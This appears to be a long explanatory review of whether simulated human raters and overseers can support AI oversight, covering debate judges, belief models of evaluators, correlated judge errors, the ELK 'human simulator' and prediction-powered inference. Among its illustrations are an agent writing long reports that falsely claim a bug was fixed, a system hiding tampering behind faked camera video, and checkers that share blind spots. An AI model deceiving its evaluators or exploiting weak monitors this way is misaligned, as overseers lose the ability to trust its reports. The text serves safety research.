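The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a separate experiment with real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

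No published surrogate appears to have reproduced the pattern in either study, though part of it may be reproducible. Chen, Chen and Li found that longer replies were more persuasive to both people and models, so a simulated target might well respond to the limit on length. Responses to speed and decisions to give away money are harder to simulate, because a model doesn't experience waiting and has no money to give. A simpler first test is whether a simulated target ranks AI persuaders in the same order as people do. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) provides a ranking of seven models based on 19,145 people, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

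Researchers can run these checks because changing someone's mind about basic income does little harm. They can't ethically find out how many people a chatbot could talk into hurting themselves or giving their savings to a scammer. A simulated target would be most valuable in those cases, but developers would have to trust it based on tests of less harmful persuasion.

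## Can a simulated overseer replace a human one?

Researchers can use a simulated overseer to test whether an oversight method would work with a person in charge. For that, the simulation must make the same mistakes a person would. Developers can also use one to oversee a real AI system, in which case it should make as few mistakes as possible. The evidence on both uses comes from chat models, because nobody appears to have tested Centaur or a similar model as an overseer.

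### Weak models as debate judges

Much of the research with simulated overseers is about debate between two AI systems, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. The hope is that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone can still identify the honest debater, because refuting a lie should be easier than telling one convincingly.

Testing debate with people is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a weaker language model as the judge and stronger ones as the debaters. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer.

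In early experiments, how much debate helped depended on what the judge could see. In 2024, Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a text the judge couldn't see, and debate helped both people and weaker models answer questions about it. The same year, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on tasks such as mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

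Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) looked for conditions under which debate helps even when nothing is hidden from the judge. A strong model solves a programming problem or an abstract puzzle and defends its answer, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The consultancy version has no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

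| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. These judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges did much less checking once a critic had spoken, summarising its objection as if it were testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most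 of the benefit. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis, because they had only five pairs and the successful ones were also the most capable.

Someone designing debates for people could use this result if people fail for the same reason. A weak model, like a human judge, knows less than the debaters, but the two may still make different mistakes. A person might also accept an objection without checking it, or might reject a good one because it contradicts something they already believe. A weak model may also know many facts that most people don't.

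*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people and models on debates from the same collection. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology, such as what happened to supersonic airliners. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate and chose again.

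| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the other three changes are statistically significant. A researcher who had used Gemma in place of people would have concluded that debate does serious harm. GPT-5.2 would have given the right direction, but it started with twice the human accuracy because it already knew most of the answers. The human result rests on only about 90 people, who went from below chance to slightly above it. Still, people who heard from a single consultant didn't improve.

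Carro and colleagues tried to remove the models' head start by prompting them with a general belief about each topic, which was true for half of the judges and false for the other half. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average starting accuracy to 52.3%, much closer to the human figure, but its accuracy depended heavily on which belief it was given. With a true belief, Claude was right 91.4% of the time before the debate and 93.4% after it. With a false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time before and 8.1% after. Debate seemed to push Claude towards the belief in its prompt, whereas people's beliefs changed from wrong to right far more often than from right to wrong. The prompt may partly explain this, since it asked the model both to answer from its assigned perspective and to change its mind if it heard good reasons.

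Simulated panels would have been misleading too. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The same method brought no significant gain for panels of models. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% before they discussed the debate to 44.0% afterward. Copies in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, whether or not it was right.

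The same group had already warned in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) that a language model is likely to be a limited replica of a human judge, particularly on subjective questions where the judge's prior beliefs matter.

### Giving the judge a person's beliefs

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared human judges with AI judges built to resemble them. They surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68. Half accepted the mainstream scientific view, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

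The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was about whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Each judge first called a claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then read three rounds of arguments from either two opposing GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the right answer half the time. The judges could ask questions, and the models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. After the last round, the judges gave a second verdict. The debate and consultant formats each produced 448 usable sessions.

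| Human judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. Consultancy made mainstream judges worse, mainly because consultants often talked them out of correct answers. When mainstream judges started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they switched 60.5% of the time, compared with 39.1% for sceptics. Judges' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right with debate, and a poorer one with consultancy.

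Some of debate's 10-point lead in final accuracy may come from better or more practised judges. The debate sessions came second, and Rahman and colleagues invited back only 51 of the 68 judges, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Starting accuracy was similar for both methods, which suggests that the returning judges didn't simply know more about the claims, but they could still have been better at weighing arguments.

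Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on the human participants, including their age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. After a debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% if they didn't. Without a persona, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, both close to the human judges' 70.1%.

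Rahman and colleagues conclude that AI judges with personas could help supervise advanced AI. Whether these judges could replace people in research depends on whether they made the same errors as human judges. Because every claim is either true or false, readers can work this out from how often the AI and human judges agreed, which the study reports.

After debate, people were wrong 29.9% of the time, and the judges with personas were wrong 21.5% of the time (taking the version whose debaters knew the persona). They disagreed with each other on 33.9% of judgements. If both were wrong on w% of judgements, they disagreed on 29.9 + 21.5 − 2w, so w is about 8.8. The AI judges therefore repeated 8.8 of every 29.9 human mistakes, or 29%. The same calculation for GPT-4o without a persona gives a very different result:

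| AI judge, after debate | Accuracy | Agreement with people | Human mistakes it repeated | Expected if errors were unrelated | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% | 67.9% | 47% | 30% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o with a persona | 78.5% | 66.1% | 29% | 22% | 0.12 |

Adding a persona made GPT-4o a better judge but a worse surrogate, because it halved the consistency between the model's errors and human errors. The model shared some human errors, but not many more than chance would produce. Ordinary human variation accounts for part of this mismatch. Two people with the same beliefs would also disagree about some claims, so even a perfect surrogate wouldn't repeat every mistake that one person made. But that variation was present with or without the persona, so it can't explain the drop in error consistency.

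Personas did help in consultancy, raising agreement with people from 52.2% to 64.7%. Prior beliefs may matter more when a judge hears only one side. A stricter test would check whether simulated mainstream judges are also easier to talk out of correct answers than simulated sceptics, and by a similar margin.

### Working out what the overseer believed

A model of an overseer could also help developers interpret real people's ratings. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling what an evaluator thinks the AI system did. Their example is the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. A developer who knows that the evaluator believed the grasp was real can infer from the high rating that the evaluator values grasping, and can then reward real grasps.

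Their belief model starts with a list of features that the evaluator cares about. It specifies how strongly each feature is present in what the system really did, and how strongly the evaluator believes it is present after seeing some evidence. It can also include limits on what the evaluator might value. The evaluator's values are a set of weights, one for each feature, so that

true value = sum of (actual strength × weight)

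rating = sum of (believed strength × weight).

The developer sees only the ratings and wants to know the true values. Suppose that an AI agent has to fix software bugs, and that the evaluator reads the agent's report but not its code. The evaluator cares about whether the bug is fixed and whether the report is long:

| What the agent did | What the evaluator believed | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed the bug and wrote a short report | Bug fixed, short report | 10 |
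| Left the bug and wrote a long report claiming success | Bug fixed, long report | 8 |

A developer who assumes that the evaluator saw what really happened will conclude that a long report with no fix is worth 8. Training would then encourage the agent to write long reports about bugs it hasn't fixed. With a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs, the developer can infer from the first rating that a fix is worth 10, and from the second that a fix and a long report together are worth 8, so the long report must be worth −2. In the second case the agent really produced a long report and no fix, so the developer can work out that its work was worth −2 even though the evaluator never discovered the failure.

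The method needs evaluators whose beliefs vary from case to case. If this evaluator had seen only long reports claiming success, every rating would be 8, and the developer couldn't tell how much of that came from the supposed fix. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings determine the value of everything the system could do. They prove that a model is complete if adding and subtracting the evaluator's beliefs, in suitable proportions, can produce every combination of features that could really occur. In the example, subtracting the first belief from the second leaves a long report and no fix, which is what the agent produced. The developer has to know what the evaluator believed, even if those beliefs were wrong.

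In practice, nobody has a full list of the features an evaluator thinks in, so Lang and Forré introduce belief model covering. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. If a model covers the evaluator's true belief model and is complete, the developer can use it in place of the true one.

A covering model can be more detailed than the evaluator's own thinking. Suppose the developer's model divides "fixed" into "works on common inputs" and "works on rare inputs", and the evaluator's idea of a fix is the average of the two. The developer's model covers the evaluator's because it can split whatever value the evaluator puts on a fix between these two features. It also needs more varied ratings. The two ratings in the table still give the long report a value of −2, but they don't determine the value of a fix that works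 only on common inputs, because the evaluator believed both times that the fix worked on both kinds of input.

Lang and Forré suggest adapting large pretrained models to provide these features. Coverage requires a linear map from the model's features to the evaluator's features that is consistent with the evaluator's beliefs. Interpretability researchers already use linear maps to translate language models' internal representations into concepts that people understand.

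The proposal is theoretical, and its hardest step is untested. A developer would need evidence that the adapted model represents what the evaluator believed about a particular piece of work, even where the model has more accurate information. The main analysis also assumes that evaluators give exact numerical scores and that the values of separate features add up. The proposal doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating values from mistakes, because it assumes that the developer already knows how the evaluator's beliefs were wrong. Developers could start collecting the missing data by asking raters what they think the system did, as well as how good the result was.

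### Letting a model do the overseeing

Developers who use AI to speed up safety research will also want help judging the results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two research proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer. It scores models on how often they agree with the experts, whether or not the experts are right, so it measures how well a model would substitute for them.

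The experts themselves often disagreed. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. At first, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Baig and colleagues then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement was 68% among the revised judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. The final test used only judgements of this kind, on pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on these 92 pairs 77% of the time. A stricter estimate, which covers only 50 of the pairs, is 83%.

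The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and almost all the others did no better than chance. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so Fable 5's score is just narrowly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. The lowest score was about 41%. A developer could get useful labels by reversing the choices of a model that reliably scored below chance, but with so few pairs, a low score may be partly bad luck.

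Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as its overall score, Fable 5 matched about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs.

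Examples of the experts' preferences helped some models but not others. In their explanations, the models often relied on simple rules, such as rules about which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A surrogate that learns this way may predict a familiar researcher's verdict on a familiar technique, but it has little basis for a prediction when a proposal contains a new idea.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Before their discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each. A model that matched the researchers' labels perfectly might therefore have learned to predict their first impressions, which could differ from what they would conclude after working on a proposal for a week.

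Other tests suggest that models are unreliable judges of research. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), Meta's Llama-3.3-70B approved every proposal that experts considered sound but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised that to 55.6%, but the model then rejected about a quarter of the sound proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals written by AI agents with the papers that research communities later published. The agents were better at finding the directions researchers were working on than at choosing the concrete approaches researchers would pursue.

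AI systems do better when a test can measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The strongest methods significantly reduced those failures, and the improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used. In work like this, researchers can use benchmark scores to judge much of the output, so they have less need to predict an expert's opinion.

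#### When the experts are wrong too

Even a model that matched the experts perfectly could be a dangerous overseer on tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, from UK AISI, focuses on these tasks, which it calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" and which also lack a clear standard of success. One example is judging from a model's results on an honesty test how it will behave when the stakes are high. Developers can't safely find out by putting the model in a position to do serious harm.

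Scientists have often shared false beliefs. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. A simulated physicist of the period would have approved papers about the aether, and its agreement with real physicists would have looked like evidence of good judgment. Experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity later led physicists to abandon the idea, but in AI safety, a shared mistake might not be discovered until a dangerous system is released.

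AISI's researchers expect errors in AI-generated safety research to be harder to catch than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that people rarely make and so don't look for. For example, an agent might put a test for hidden misbehaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Records of people reviewing each other's work would contain few such mistakes, so a surrogate trained on those records would have little basis for predicting whether a reviewer would notice one.

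The paper's other main concern is how developers combine evidence. Suppose three reviews each miss 10% of dangerous systems. All three will miss the same dangerous system only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they make the same errors. Three copies of one simulated overseer would make nearly the same errors, and so might three different models trained on similar data. A developer who treated their verdicts as independent would greatly underestimate the risk, even if each verdict was as accurate as claimed.

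AISI's researchers see two possible ways to train agents for such tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge reliably, but would then have to predict how well the training carries over to tasks where nobody can check the results. Developers could also use scalable oversight to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Debate is one such method, but the researchers doubt that existing versions are sufficient, because none has a good way to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are related.

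## Is it circular to check AI systems with models of human judgement?

A check is circular when it relies on the thing it is meant to establish. Several objections to using models as surrogates for people take this form. Developers need people's answers to show that a surrogate works, but they most want a surrogate where they have no such answers. The answers they do have may have been written by chatbots. The surrogate may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks, or as the people it replaces. New human data can reduce some of these problems, but not all.

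### Validating a surrogate without human answers

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a common procedure called validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a model matches people on some tasks, then use it alone on related ones. The paper cites a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, only one of which tested the models on new scenarios.

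Good average results can hide failures on particular subjects. Hullman and colleagues discuss a comparison of language models with 156 published experiments. The rate at which the models reproduced the main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. Some models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so a surrogate could warn developers about biases that raters don't have.

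Even small errors can ruin a comparison. Suppose that people approve 70% of one assistant's answers and 64% of another's, and that a surrogate predicts 67% for both. Each prediction is off by only 3 points and the average error is zero, but the surrogate shows no difference between the assistants. To rule this out, the developer would have to know that the surrogate's errors are unrelated to whatever the test compares. As Hullman and colleagues point out, anyone who could be confident of that would no longer need the surrogate.

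Crockett and Messeri (2025), in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, apply a similar worry to psychology. They warn that surrogates will lead researchers to believe their findings apply more widely than they do, although enthusiasts hope surrogates will let researchers study a wider range of people and settings. Crockett (2026), in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, adds that language models entrench the viewpoints that dominate their training data, and that companies such as OpenAI don't disclose what those data contain. A surrogate might therefore give a forecast for a group it has little data on, with nothing to show that the forecast is worse than usual.

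A published reply, *AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, calls this critique correct but incomplete. It distinguishes surrogates that replace participants from tools that make research on diverse people easier and are used alongside human validation. This is a reasonable defence of the tools, but it gives up on replacing participants, which is what a developer short of raters wants to do.

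A broader reply is that all measurement extrapolates from calibrated cases. If a manufacturer checks a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, people can trust it at temperatures in between because physics explains why the liquid expands steadily over that range. But nobody has a comparable theory of when a language model will keep predicting people correctly, and the transfer failures on gambles and unfamiliar experiments show that these models often don't.

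Random sampling can partly substitute for a theory. If a developer has a complete list of the cases that matter, people can judge a random selection of them. If a surrogate matches people on 170 of 200 cases drawn at random from 10,000, the developer can estimate that it would match them on about 85% of the whole list, give or take 5 percentage points. Hullman and colleagues note that such an estimate holds even if the model had memorised some of the cases. But the estimate doesn't cover cases outside the list, such as the answers of a future model, and sampling doesn't help where an experiment on people would be unethical.

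Developers can also avoid the problem by leaving the final decision to people. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) recommends that, for populations with no human benchmark, researchers treat simulated results as hypotheses and test them on whatever small human samples they can get. This approach suits the search for better rating procedures. A surrogate can pick ten promising versions of a procedure out of several hundred, and people can then test those ten. A bad surrogate may waste money or discard a good version, but it can't make a bad version pass.

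### Contaminated human data

Contamination can make a surrogate look better than it is, for example when its base model's training text describes the experiments used to test it. Suppose 50 of 100 test experiments appeared in that text, and the surrogate predicts the main result of 90% of those and 60% of the others. Its measured success rate is 75%, but on new experiments it would be 60%. To avoid this, researchers can use a base model whose training data are public, or test the surrogate on experiments carried out after the base model's training data end. Hullman and colleagues find that few researchers check for contamination.

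The other cause is that the supposed human answers may come from a chatbot. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes participants who automate tedious answers and others who hand a whole study to an AI agent that can operate a browser. If a surrogate uses the same chatbot, part of its test compares the chatbot with itself. Suppose the surrogate really agrees with people 70% of the time, but 20% of the "human" ratings are copies of the chatbot's own. Measured agreement is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 100%, or 76%, and a larger share of copied ratings would raise it further.

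Estimates of how often AI is used to answer online surveys vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same short survey on two recruitment platforms and flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific for using language models, compared with 83.7% of 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, between 6% and 41% of participants failed tests designed to catch AI agents, depending on the platform. The tests also wrongly flagged 2.4% of people who took them in person.

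Other findings are more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific, which sells access to participants, funded the study and built the detection tool. In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, nearly a third admitted to using language models in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's business school. Fewer than 10% said they did so very frequently.

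These figures measure different things. Someone who occasionally asks a chatbot to improve a sentence would count in the last survey but might pass every test for AI agents. Still, the choice of platform clearly matters a lot, and a developer can't assume that paid ratings are human. The choices13k gambles also came from Mechanical Turk, but researchers collected them years before chat assistants became widely available.

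Platforms now try to detect AI use. Prolific's *Authenticity checks* describes a system that looks for more than 15 behaviours, such as pasting text and switching between browser tabs. In the company's tests, 98.7% of the answers the system flagged involved AI, and it wrongly flagged 0.6% of genuine answers. Neither figure measures the share of AI-written answers the system misses. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers online. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, and only five of those 44 used automated detectors. Ratings are probably harder to check than written answers, because a click on answer A or answer B leaves no text to examine.

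A developer can reduce contamination by paying people to rate answers under supervision, or by using records from before chat assistants existed. The old records contain no judgements of today's AI outputs, so the developer will still need some new data, which will probably be expensive.

Real human ratings may not measure what researchers think they do, either. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines SummEval, a set of human ratings of summaries that researchers often use to validate judge models. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. Later researchers gave judge models other definitions of fluency and other scales, and had them judge summaries one at a time or in pairs. They then treated agreement with the original ratings as evidence of validity. A fair test would give the surrogate the same task and instructions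 as the human raters.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

AISI's warning against treating related verdicts as independent applies even when checkers share only some of their errors. Suppose an AI system's work contains 1,000 serious faults and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, only 10 faults (1%) get past both. If the second checker still misses 10% overall but repeats 80% of the first one's 100 misses, 80 faults (8%) get past both. The second checker then catches only 20 of the 100 faults that the first one missed, instead of 90.

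Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

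A judge model therefore tends to overrate models that make the same mistakes it does. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Preventing a judge from marking its own answers is not enough to avoid this bias if it still marks those of a closely related model.

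Panels of judges don't remove the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and measured ρ, the average correlation between two judges' errors. They converted this into the number of independent judges that would provide the same amount of statistical information:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges on the panel. The table gives their results on 400 pairs of answers.

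| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | ρ | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models and five small open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models came from different companies, but together they provided little more independent evidence than one judge would. They were still the most accurate panel here, so a panel's accuracy doesn't depend only on independence. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, however, their majority vote was right 68.0% of the time, slightly less than their average individual accuracy of 71%.

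If two checkers each miss a share m of the faults, the share missed by both is m² + ρm(1 − m). With m at 10% and ρ at 0.56, that is 6.0%, much closer to the 8% in the example than to the 1% for independent checkers. But wrong reference labels may explain some of the measured correlation. If 3% of the labels were wrong, judges with 92% measured accuracy and otherwise independent errors would still show a ρ of about 0.3, because most of them would be scored as wrong on the same mislabelled pairs.

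Taking repeated votes from one model doesn't help much, and neither does using a model of a different design. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested repeated votes from one small Qwen model, and using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared chat models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no reasoning. On Jev's most confident errors, the chat models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

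Nobody appears to have measured how many errors a cognition-trained surrogate shares with the chat models it might check. Centaur is only a light adjustment of Llama, so it could easily have the same gaps in knowledge as a chat assistant built on Llama. But behavioural fine-tuning might make its errors more human and less like the assistant's. A developer could measure the overlap by planting known faults in an assistant's work and counting how many both the surrogate and a judge model miss. Hossain and colleagues recommend something similar, using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and the errors that judges share.

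Checking a surrogate against trusted answers works only if those answers are right. If people wrote them and missed a fault, a surrogate that misses the same fault will be scored as correct.

### Predicting belief instead of reporting the truth

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a case in which copying human judgement defeats the purpose of asking an AI system what it knows. In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions. The system then chooses the actions whose forecast looks best to people.

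Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture of it. To predict that picture correctly, the predictor must internally represent the tampering with the camera. The developers therefore train another component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal information. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

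Two very different reporters would do equally well in that training. One, which the report calls the direct translator, puts the predictor's inferences into human terms. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the list of actions.

| What happened | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
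| The vault stopped a thief (training case) | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly took the diamond (training case) | No | No |
| A thief took it and faked the video (new case) | No | Yes |

The direct translator never scores higher than the human simulator on the training cases. If people mislabel any of these cases, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces their mistakes. Christiano and colleagues want a method that would work even in the worst case. They reject this one because training could produce a human simulator, though they don't predict that it will.

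The Alignment Research Center (ARC) later held a competition for solutions. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among situations that fit what the person saw. Its answers would vary more without being more truthful.

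A faithful surrogate is a human simulator by design. If a developer used one to label 100 cases of undetectable tampering, the human simulator would match all 100 labels and the direct translator would match none. Training on those labels would penalise the direct translator for reporting honestly. Buying more ratings from people who saw the same video would make this worse, because each new label would repeat the mistake.

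Evidence helps when it doesn't depend on how the situation looks to a person. Somebody could open the vault, for example. A developer can test code on inputs that the AI system never saw, or test a research agent on problems with known answers. This kind of evidence is hard to get for the tasks that worry AISI's researchers most, such as predicting how a model will behave when the stakes are high.

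The human simulator is a problem only when someone treats its answer as the truth. A developer can still use it to test how human overseers would react. Comparing its answers with those of a more accurate judge model could show where people are likely to be fooled, but would miss cases where the judge model makes the same mistake.

### The case against modelling people at all

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models* that AI developers should consider building systems that model people as little as possible. One of their reasons is that human models weaken later human checks. In their example, an AI system designs public transport for a new city, and reviewers like the result. Their approval is good evidence that the design works if the system knew nothing about what people approve of. But if the system used a model of human approval to produce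 the design, the reviewers would probably have liked it whether or not it worked.

A developer who trains an assistant to satisfy a model of human judgement will learn very little by auditing the assistant with the same model, just as a teacher learns little by testing students on questions they have already seen. Over-optimisation can also make the audit misleading. Real people are a better check, but if the model is accurate, training the assistant to satisfy it also trains the assistant to please them.

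Their other concern is manipulation. A system that predicts people well has much of the knowledge it would need to deceive them, and overseers may struggle to tell from its internal workings whether it is using that knowledge honestly. They would more easily notice if a system meant for physics started to reason about people. The danger isn't purely theoretical, since an adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a model of human players went on to steer real people's choices in a simple game.

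The main counterargument is that avoiding human models would mean giving up a lot of human oversight, because a system learns about people from their feedback on its reasoning. Many useful tasks also require some understanding of people. How much a system needs may depend more on its task than on who supervises it (AlphaFold, for example, needs no model of human psychology), which is a reason to direct AI towards physics and engineering before sales and marketing.

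Chat assistants have already learned much about human judgement from human writing, and they persuade people better than expert debaters do. Refusing to build surrogates wouldn't remove that knowledge. A surrogate adds an inexpensive target that a system can practise on any number of times, but developers can control this. They could keep the surrogate they use for audits out of training, restrict who can query it, and save some human reviewers for a final check whose results are never used in training.

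### Where human data would help

A practical test for circularity is whether more answers from people could show a developer that the surrogate is wrong. New answers could reveal errors caused by contaminated data, provided that they really come from people. They could also expose poor predictions about a neglected group or an unfamiliar kind of task, as long as researchers can safely ask people the question. Cost is the main obstacle in these cases, and statistical methods that combine a small human sample with many simulated answers may reduce it.

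Checking an AI system with a model of human judgement is partly circular when the two share errors. Trusted examples labelled by people can reveal faults that both models miss, but only if the labellers caught those faults.

The human simulator problem makes checking circular when a developer wants to know whether something is safe and has only human approval as evidence. A perfect surrogate would match every new human answer, including the wrong ones, so comparing it with more human answers would not reveal the errors. Auditing an assistant with the surrogate that trained it is also circular, but developers can avoid this by using a separate check.

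Serious manipulation is different because nobody can ethically run the experiments. The developer will therefore never have the data that could, in principle, settle the question.

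## How many real human ratings are still needed?

Prediction-powered inference uses a small random sample of human ratings to correct the average of a large number of simulated ones. It works even when the model producing the simulated ratings is badly biased, but the number of human ratings it saves depends on how well the simulated ratings correlate with human ones from case to case. For ratings of AI outputs, it will often save less than half of the human ratings that would otherwise be needed.

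### Correcting the average

The estimate has two parts:

estimate = mean surrogate rating on a large set + mean of (human rating − surrogate rating) on a small set rated by both.

Suppose a company wants to know what share of a health assistant's answers ordinary raters would approve. It has 20,000 answers and picks 400 at random for people to rate, one person per answer. The surrogate rates all 20,000. On the 400, the results are:

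| | Surrogate approves | Surrogate rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Person approves | 256 | 8 |
| Person rejects | 52 | 84 |

People approved 264 of the 400 sampled answers (66%) and the surrogate approved 308 (77%), so the correction is −11 points. If the surrogate approves 78% of the other 19,600 answers, the estimate is 78 − 11 = 67%. This is one point above the human approval rate in the sample because the surrogate approved a slightly smaller share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than average.

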